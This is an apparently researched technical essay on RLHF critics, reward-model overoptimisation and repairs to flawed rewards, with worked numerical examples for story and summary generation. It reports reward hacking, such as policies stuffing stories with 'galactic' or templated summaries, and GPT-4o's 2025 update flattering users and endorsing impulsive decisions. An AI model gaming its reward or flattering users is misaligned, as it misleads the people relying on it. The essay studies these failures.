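Suppose the critic's forecast is off by 0.1 on each of two prompts, and returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first and 0.05 on the second. Adding the squared forecast error to the variance of the returns gives 0.26 and 0.0125, so the first prompt's squared gradients are typically about 21 times as large, even though both forecasts need the same correction. The noise in the returns doesn't change the best forecast, but in a limited batch it can obscure the corrections for other prompts. The problem grows as the critic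 improves, because its forecast error shrinks while the noise remains.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed this on 1,536 responses from three stages of training on open-ended coding problems, which have graded scores rather than a pass or fail. To correct it, they divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns. In the example, the two sums become 1.04 and 5, so the second prompt now counts for more because the critic's error on it is large relative to the noise. GRPO divides the policy's advantages by a similar standard deviation, whereas this method changes only how the critic learns.

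Zhou and colleagues also found a problem with excluding answers cut off by the length limit. A critic that never trains on these answers predicts the average reward of finished answers only. Suppose half the stories finish, with an average reward of 1.4, and the rest score 0. A critic trained only on finished stories predicts 1.4, so finishing a typical story has no advantage. A critic trained on all the stories predicts 0.7, so finishing a typical story has an advantage of 0.7. When they excluded unfinished answers from both the critic's and the policy's training, nearly every answer eventually reached the limit. EasyPPO excludes unfinished answers only from the policy's updates.

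Together with smaller batches for the critic, these changes raised the best score from 12.90 to 14.82 on the coding problems, from 64.06 to 65.52 on competition mathematics, and from 39.48 to 43.22 on a search task. Stability improved more clearly. On the coding problems, none of three EasyPPO runs collapsed, compared with two of three runs of the strongest alternative. The experiments also give another reason to be cautious about explained variance. With the type of critic that *Start Classifying* proposes, it approached 1 on the coding problems only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a failing policy's returns are easy to predict.

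Zhou and colleagues didn't train on creative writing, so what follows is inference. A request for a short story probably produces a wider spread of scores than a request for a one-sentence summary. If so, story prompts would dominate the critic's updates and make its forecasts for summaries less accurate. Reweighting would reduce this imbalance, but the spread comes from the reward model's scores, which include its biases. If the policy pads half its stories for a prompt and the reward model overrates padding, that prompt will look noisy even if all the stories are equally good.

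### The case for dropping the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF doesn't need a critic. A critic reduces noise in the updates, but they expected little harmful noise because the policy starts as a capable language model with few plausible choices at each step. In the model they examined, after the first token of a reply, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability, and the 16 most likely together had over 90%. They also argued that only the finished text gets a meaningful reward, so an algorithm can treat the whole text as one choice.

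Their results fit this argument. The moving average of past rewards matched a learned baseline on summaries and did slightly better on dialogue, where it won 37.9% of comparisons to the learned baseline's 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% to 52.3% with the other. They also added random noise to the rewards, but they compared RLOO only with a method that trains on the best of several samples, so the test doesn't show whether a critic would have helped with the noise.

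Another possible explanation for these results, based on the 2026 work, is that the learned baseline brought no benefit because it was badly trained. A critic that gives nearly the same forecast throughout a text adds little to a simple average. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't measure flattening, so this remains a guess, but later results show that better training can make a critic useful. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, matched or beat a group-based method on mathematics while sampling only one response per prompt. Their changes included keeping the critic's forecasts within the range of possible rewards and training it only on observed returns.

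The group mean still has an advantage, because it requires no prediction of how hard a prompt is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes this case, but notes that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. Such ties should be rare with a reward model, which gives graded scores. A single forecast from a critic can also be far off. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), forecasts for partly written answers missed the average final reward by 0.211 on average, while an average over 16 continuations missed it by 0.065. For continuations still unfinished after 10,000 more tokens, that average used later forecasts. The comparison somewhat favours the group, because its average included some of the same final rewards used as the standard.

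For summaries, Ahmadian and colleagues' 2024 experiments are still more direct evidence than the 2026 measurements of critic error, even though their version of PPO may have been poorly tuned. They used learned reward models on summaries and dialogue, while the 2026 measurements come from mathematics, code, games and agent tasks, mostly with right-or-wrong rewards. Pan and colleagues caution that explained variance may behave differently with learned reward models. Qi and colleagues' method also helped when the reward came from a grading rubric, which is somewhat closer to judging a story, but none of these studies tested a critic on fiction.

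## What flawed rewards do to the text a model writes

Training moves the policy towards the texts that the reward model scores highest, whichever baseline the algorithm uses. At first these are usually better texts. If training goes on long enough, the policy produces texts that score well for reasons other than quality, and the scores alone don't show when this begins.

### Summaries that score well and read badly

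In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries. They varied the drift penalty, so some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training, raters liked them less even as the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

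The researchers published samples from one of the heavily trained policies, whose summaries followed a template. Whether the post was about a broken fridge, a wish to learn gymnastics or a roommate's rent, the summary usually described someone "stubbornly" doing or delaying something despite a reasonable compromise. The summaries repeated the same misspellings and often ended in "pls halp", but they still gave the rough gist of each post.

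Their later reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other raters preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest of these reward models preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

### A scaling law for overoptimisation

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human ratings would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

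They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is the average of the log-ratio in the drift penalty. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

gain from picking the best of n samples = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times that value. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5.

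| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer before the gold score fell. In these experiments the drift penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

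Gao and colleagues also considered whether noise alone could cause the fall. If a score is the sum of quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, texts that score 2 points above average are on average 1 point better. Half of the extra score is noise, but higher scores still mean better texts. The fall must therefore have another cause, and they mostly attribute it to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. By this argument, a critic that only averaged out noise would not prevent the fall.

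The law does not account for the raters' biases, because the gold model defines what is good. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### What researchers have found since

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

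Training on a flawed reward can make the quality of a model's text rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work in which quality rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, depending on how the reward's errors relate to the texts that optimisation favours.

The effect of reward errors also depends on how rare the largest ones are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if huge errors are extremely rare, as with normally distributed noise, loosening the drift penalty can lead to ever better text. If huge errors are more common, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while writing no better than the starting model, even with the penalty in place. In the reward models they measured, huge errors seemed to be rare enough to fall into the first, safer case.

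More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

largest gain = σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p were 1 and K were large, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit by only 37%.

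Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern, even when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. The results rule out gains proportional to M or its square root, but barely distinguish √log M from log M for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing samples rather than training a policy. They also didn't use human preferences, so their test doesn't cover biases that raters share.

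Two experiments from October 2026 show this fall in quality in fiction. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy with the reward model from *LitBench*, which Fein and colleagues had fitted to Reddit votes. They used a group mean instead of a critic. The policy's score on an outside creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Science fiction may do well on that forum, but readers had not voted for the word to appear in every story.

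Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that the more accurate reward model was often worse to train with. They taught reward models of several sizes to imitate a 32-billion-parameter judge that agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time. On human-written stories, models that reasoned before giving a verdict matched this judge more often than models that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the reasoning models peaked at a lower rating from the large judge. In one pair of runs, the policy trained with the reasoning model peaked at 803 and fell to 501, while the other peaked at 961.

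This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, in which a checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much harm it did. The cause is less clear here, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of model by different methods. Their standard of quality was itself a trained model, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Goblins

Deployed models have picked up similar habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that began with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI later traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word about 78 times as often as all others.

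The instructions could have caused some of this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards, comparing outputs for the same task with and without the two creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs that contained them. OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference in reward was, but training can amplify even a small one.

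The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same weights produce every style, so a habit learned in one can appear in another. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers use a model's outputs in later fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to write the same words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, though, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Removing a flawed reward leaves its effects in texts that developers have already collected. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding tool not to mention the creatures.

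### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

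Giving users' ratings more weight can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one, even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward gives the honest reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings are multiplied by 0.3 and added to the main reward, the honest reply scores 1.06 and the flattering one 0.94. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores 1.18 and the honest one 1.12.

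The results of OpenAI's checks before release were mostly good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on users' immediate approval. Gao and colleagues' law does not cover this kind of error, in which the reward and the raters' approval rise together.

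The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI doesn't mention a critic in its accounts of either the goblins or the flattery, so neither case is evidence about what critics do.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Sameness is easiest to see when the request is open-ended. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving five versions of the request "write a story" to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

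The researchers chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so a high percentage was likely. Comparing the stories with other text is more informative. The table gives occurrences per million words in the generated stories, in 2,700 contemporary novels, and in the fiction used to train OLMo 3, the only one of the four model families whose training data they could inspect.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | OLMo 3 pretraining | OLMo 3 post-training |
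|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data doesn't explain their dominance. They suggest that training to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters might push models towards the safest stories, but they haven't tested this.

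These words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. The increase alone doesn't show that preference training favoured the words, because the researchers counted only the winning text in each preference pair. If the losing texts contained the words just as often, the comparisons would not have trained the policy to use them more.

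Under the formula for the best policy with a drift penalty, a slight preference would have been enough to make the words common. Suppose a starting model used one of the words in 4% of its stories, and those stories scored 0.52 higher than the others, which corresponds to raters choosing them 63% of the time. If the drift penalty's strength, β, were 0.1, the trained policy would use the words in 88% of its stories. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the gap in scores.

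Removing particular words may not solve the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 20 models in four languages in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Without any countermeasure, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When they banned the usual names, the models began to overuse new ones and chose fewer than half as many real names.

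### Familiarity bias and other causes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured raters' preference for familiar text, which could make stories more alike. This preference doesn't explain names such as "Elara" well, because their formula rewards text to which a base model assigns high probability, and "Elara" is almost absent from both novels and pretraining data. Familiarity bias might still favour the quiet villages and gentle plots in the stories where the name appears.

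The timing also suggests other causes. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and measured how well an unrelated base model could predict the models' stories. After training, the stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25% less in the other. Nearly all of the change came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences. Raters' choices can't have caused that part directly, but they may have influenced it indirectly if an older chatbot wrote the examples and passed on its habits.

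The study also tested whether the models came to prefer predictable stories when acting as judges. The estimated preference grew by less than one percentage point at every stage, and the data are consistent with an increase of at most about five points on the pairs that differed most. The models' response to the word "creative" changed more. When asked which of two texts was more creative, one fine-tuned model chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time. Every model passed this check when asked which was "better". The study covered only ten prompts and used language models as judges, so it doesn't show whether reward models fitted to human ratings prefer predictable text.

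Other studies disagree about which stage of training matters most for variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared three versions of OLMo 3 and found that the effect of the same training method depended on the earlier data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise found that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety. Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure variety, since stories can be individually predictable and still differ from one another.

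Optimisation can also reduce variety even without a bias towards familiar text. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites a proof that preference learning with a drift penalty can amplify whichever preference is already dominant. The penalty may also affect tone. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that RLHF makes summaries less emotional, and links this to earlier evidence that the penalty favours cautious choices when preferences are uncertain.

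Familiarity bias probably contributes to the sameness of the stories but isn't the main cause. The bias in ratings is well supported, but fine-tuning data and amplification can produce much of that sameness without it. A clearer test would be to train two policies from the same starting model, one on comparisons with the bias and one on comparisons with it removed, and compare how much their stories vary.

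### When an error in the reward helps

Some errors in a reward do no damage, and a few speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a theoretical study from Princeton, classify errors by their effect on a particular policy. In the simplest version of their model, each possible text has a log-weight, which determines its probability, and training changes it at this rate:

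push on a text = its probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

The term in brackets is the advantage. The formula multiplies it by the text's probability, so a decent text that the policy often writes can gain weight much faster than an excellent one it rarely writes.

Suppose the policy can write 72 stories about a lighthouse. It writes an excellent one 1% of the time, a decent one 29% of the time, and each of 70 bad ones 1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the excellent story, 0.8 for the decent one and −1 for each bad one, the values that Shang and colleagues use in their simulations. Now suppose a flawed reward model gives the decent story −1 as well. This lowers the average reward from −0.458 to −0.98.

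| Story | Probability | Push, true rewards | Push, flawed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Decent | 29% | 0.365 | −0.006 |
| Each bad one | 1% | −0.005 | −0.0002 |

With the true rewards, the decent story gains weight 25 times as fast as the excellent one. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the excellent story becomes less likely at first. Once the policy writes the decent story almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and training pushes the policy only weakly towards the excellent one. With the flawed rewards, only the excellent story gains weight. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best text starts out rare enough, such an error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount.

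Reward errors are harmless if they affect texts that the policy almost never writes. They are usually harmless if the mistaken score is still below the average for the policy's texts, because training then discourages the text anyway. One familiar harmful error is scoring a bad text above the best one. A middling score for a bad text can also do harm if the policy writes that text often enough to get stuck writing it.

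By this classification, a bias towards familiar text is harmful. Familiar stories tend to be the ones the policy already writes often, so overrating them makes it more likely to keep producing mediocre work. A reward model that underrated clichés might help a policy move beyond them. These are inferences from the theory, which assumes a single prompt and exact gradients. They also depend on how similar the stories are, since learning to write the decent story may be a useful step if it shares many features with the excellent one.

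Shang and colleagues used the classification to improve on the standard accuracy test for reward models. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if every worse text scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the measure of true quality. The new test was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

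## Repairs to the ratings, the reward model and the critic

Developers can try to repair a flawed reward at four points: the ratings, the reward model, the score it passes to training, and the critic. Some repairs add new evidence about which texts are good. Others only make training steadier, so the policy still learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. In the earlier example, a fresh lighthouse story scored 0.8 and a clichéd one scored 1.0. Training will favour the fresh story only if a repair makes it score higher than the clichéd one.

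### Correcting many ratings with a few reliable ones

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of reliable ratings to correct a large set of unreliable ones. Their method works on labels that mark a single response as good (1) or bad (0), as a thumbs-up does, rather than on comparisons. For each response, a network estimates two error rates: μ, the chance that raters mark it bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. The reward model then trains on a corrected label:

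corrected label = (label − ν) ÷ (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose raters like length, so they approve every good long story but also 30% of the bad ones. An approval of a long story keeps its value of 1, and a rejection becomes −0.43. Across the bad long stories, 30% approvals and 70% rejections then average to zero, the correct value. Because the error rates can differ from text to text, the method can in principle correct a shared bias as well as random errors.

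The network adjusts the rates until the corrected labels, paired with features of the texts, match the reliable set as closely as possible, so the reliable ratings add information about quality. To test this, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels in each of three datasets as the reliable set and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied between texts. The table shows how much of the variation in unflipped test labels each reward model explained. A negative figure means that the model predicted the labels less accurately than a constant prediction would.

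| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

The researchers trained policies only with the reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, the correction raised one policy's safety score from 0.665 to 0.794 and another's from 0.522 to 0.696. People probably agree more about whether a response is dangerous than about whether a story is good, so the gains may not carry over to fiction.

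The "reliable" labels in these experiments were the datasets' original ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured raters' preference for familiar text in one of those datasets, HelpSteer, so a perfect correction would restore that preference. The method also assumes that every response has one true label. In one of the paper's examples, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and the method may treat a rater who prefers empathy as mistaken. If it were applied to stories, a small panel of trusted raters could overrule everyone with different tastes.

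### Removing a single bias from the reward model

If developers already know about a bias, they can try to remove it from the reward model directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues do this for length by comparing the model's internal representations of long and short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the representation h of every response before the model computes a score:

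repaired representation = h − (p · h)p

This worked reasonably well for length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer in a list. When five reward models each picked the best of 64 responses to general requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise get right. Removing an internal direction for agreement with the user couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to favour a user's correct answer, because the models' internal signals for agreement and correctness overlap.

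Clichés may be hard to separate from quality in the same way. The features that make a story familiar can also make it easy to follow, so removing them might lower the scores of clear writing. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues mostly tested questions with known answers, so their results don't establish whether this is true of clichés.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to remove biases without having to name each one. Their reward model adds up a set of non-negative factors, and training pushes most of them towards zero, keeping those that help to explain raters' choices. They report less overoptimisation and better results on unfamiliar data. The method should discard accidental patterns, such as those produced by a few misclicks on shipwreck stories. But a preference for length that most raters share explains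 many choices, so nothing in this design would remove it. VRPO's information bottleneck has the same limitation.

### When the pressure moves to another bias

Removing one bias can make another worse. The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both shifts. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words and reward models already favour confident answers.

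The result of a repair also depends on the model that training starts from. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any long story and 0.2 to any clichéd one, all the stories are equally good, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1. Developers then remove the bonus for length. The formula for the best policy with a drift penalty gives these shares of clichéd stories after training:

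| What the starting model writes | Clichéd stories, before the repair | Clichéd stories, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Half long and fresh, half short and clichéd | 50% | 88% |
| Half long and clichéd, half short and fresh | 98% | 88% |

For the first starting model, the two bonuses had offset each other, so removing one leaves the other with its full effect. For the second model, the same repair reduces clichés. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of texts would give the same result in both cases.

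*Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that no test on a fixed set of texts can separate a successful repair from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every text. Testers have to optimise against the repaired reward and check what else changed. None of 30 published studies of such repairs reported enough to rule out a shift. The paper recommends using at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For stories, developers would also need to track clichés and stock names, and they can only track the features they think of.

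### Scoring with a written rubric

A rubric makes the reasons for a score visible. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the document in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave into 329 separate criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

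reward = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

The researchers had the same language model rank responses with the document as a guide, then fitted the weights to its rankings. With Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged flattery even though the document discourages it. The weight was near zero with Qwen3 14B and negative with GPT-OSS 20B.

In an ordinary reward model, this fault would be hidden among billions of parameters. Here the researchers could see it and replace the weight with a penalty. To test the result, they asked the trained models to rate the same poem or mathematical solution after the user had said they liked it and after the user had said they disliked it. Larger penalties narrowed the gap between the ratings for all three models, including for arguments, a type of text absent from training. Some gap remained, partly because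 the grading was imprecise. A version that forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviour gave similar results.

The penalty adds the developers' decision that flattery is bad, which was missing from the rankings. A rubric can also keep out a bias that its criteria can't represent. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policy, while rubric-based ones passed on very little. The relevant criterion records whether a response treats people differently by gender, but not which gender it favours, so the fitted weights can't directly reward stereotypes.

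For the same reason, a rubric can't directly reward a quality that nobody has managed to write down. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss more in creative writing than in code or mathematics, so a rubric for stories would probably exclude some of the bias but also miss some of the craft.

These experiments also do little to test whether a model can learn to exploit the rubric. Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool and fine-tuned the model on it. In reinforcement learning, the model would keep producing new texts and could find ones that satisfy the criteria without being good.

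### A reward model that compares stories

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model for creative writing. It first writes criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a horror story or warmth for a greeting card, then uses them to choose between two texts. They trained it on about 43,000 story comparisons from *LitBench* and 6,000 comparisons of short Chinese greetings.

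The 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.7% on *LitBench*, compared with 68.8% for the same model before this training and about 78% for the best earlier reward models. It is unclear what the 80.7% measures, because the paper describes it as agreement with other language models but compares it with figures that *LitBench* reported for agreement with readers' votes. If the votes are the standard, the new model predicts the preferences of one forum's readers slightly better than earlier models did. Those votes are evidence of quality, but only as that forum's readers see it.

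Wei and colleagues then used the reward model to train policies with GRPO. The policy wrote six texts for each prompt, and each text received a reward of +2 if the reward model preferred it to another text drawn at random from the group, or −2 if not. The 8-billion-parameter policy's score on WritingBench, a general test of writing, rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. On the test's literature and art prompts, it rose from 73.7 to 80.8.

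These gains can't all be attributed to the reward model, because training also penalised the policy for writing long pieces without a plan, for planning short ones, and for straying outside set length limits. A language model graded WritingBench, so the scores don't show whether readers liked the texts more. Comparing each text with a single rival also adds noise to the reward. Even with a perfect judge, the third-best of six stories would earn +2 only 60% of the time, because it would beat three of its five possible rivals.

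### Bounded rewards and ranks

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change how training uses its scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score with a number between 0 and 1:

reward = σ(score − score of a reference text)

The policy's reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer its text to a reference text that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. A score 4 points above the reference's gives a reward of 0.982, and a score 8 points above gives 0.9997, so extreme scores add almost nothing to the reward.

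Bounded rewards also make the critic's task easier. Large rewards make returns more variable, which makes them harder to predict and can lead to overly large updates. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much steadier with bounded rewards. Their method also helped less under GRPO, which has no critic, and this suggests that the method works partly by steadying the critic.

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on general requests and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained policies' responses with the starting model's. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% for the policy trained on raw scores and 70.8% for the policy trained on bounded rewards. Two of the paper's authors also judged a policy trained with bounded rewards on another dataset. One preferred its responses to those of the starting model 70.0% of the time, and the other 71.5%.

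The comparison with raw scores partly reflects a weak drift penalty. In other runs, Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the policy trained on raw scores won more often. Bounding the reward with a logistic function has a similar effect to raising β. The function's slope is never more than a quarter, so each extra point of score adds at most a quarter of a point of reward, while the drift penalty stays the same.

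Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the best checkpoint improves little, and that the main benefit is a longer period in which developers can safely stop training. VRPO had a similar benefit in the phone-assistant experiment. Neither method adds information about quality. With a reference score of 0.9, for example, the clichéd lighthouse story still earns more than the fresh one, at 0.525 compared with 0.475.

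Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, use only the order of the scores within a group. They reward each text by the share of its group that it equals or beats, counting itself, then subtract the group's average reward. The method has no critic. The table shows this calculation for two groups of four stories.

| Scores in the group | Share equalled or beaten | Advantages |
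|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 1.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.125, −0.125, −0.375 |
| 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 | 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.3125, 0.0625, 0.0625, −0.4375 |

An extremely high score can no longer dominate the update, because it counts only as first place. But a lead of 0.01 counts nearly as much as a lead of 0.3, so the method magnifies trivial differences, much as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation. Zhu, Xu and colleagues report steadier results than GRPO across reward models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, each step keeps the new policy's win rate against the old one at 50% or higher. That win rate is based on the reward model's scores, so a policy could meet the guarantee while its stories grow more clichéd.

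### Giving the critic more context

Venkatraman and colleagues use the term "privileged value function" for a critic given information hidden from the policy. In their tests on 4-billion-parameter models, the critic received the correct answer for reasoning puzzles and Sudoku, and the policy's three other attempts for a program-reasoning task. The privileged critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic did in all four comparisons, and higher rewards than the group mean did in the three comparisons that included it.

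The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed correctly, while a critic that has the solution only needs to compare the two grids.

Giving the critic extra context improves its predictions without changing what training rewards. Suppose the reward model scores lighthouse stories with either a lenient rubric or a strict one, equally often, and the policy isn't given the rubric. At the point where the story can turn fresh or clichéd, the reward model's bias makes the clichéd version score 0.2 higher under both rubrics. A perfect critic predicts 0.9 without the rubric; with it, the prediction is 1.3 if the rubric is lenient and 0.5 if it is strict.

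| Rubric | Story | Score | Advantage, critic without rubric | Advantage, critic with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Fresh | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Lenient | Clichéd | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Strict | Fresh | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Strict | Clichéd | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

With either critic, the fresh story's advantage averages −0.1 over the two rubrics and the clichéd story's averages +0.1. The extra context cuts the average squared advantage from 0.17 to 0.01, so the policy needs far fewer stories to learn which choice earns more, but it still learns to choose the cliché. To change that, developers would have to give the reward model a rubric that penalises clichés, which would change the scores themselves.

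As with any baseline, the context must not depend on the word the policy is about to choose. It can include a reference answer, a rubric or other drafts of the story, but not an editor's comments on the finished story. If λ is below 1, the critic must also be exact.

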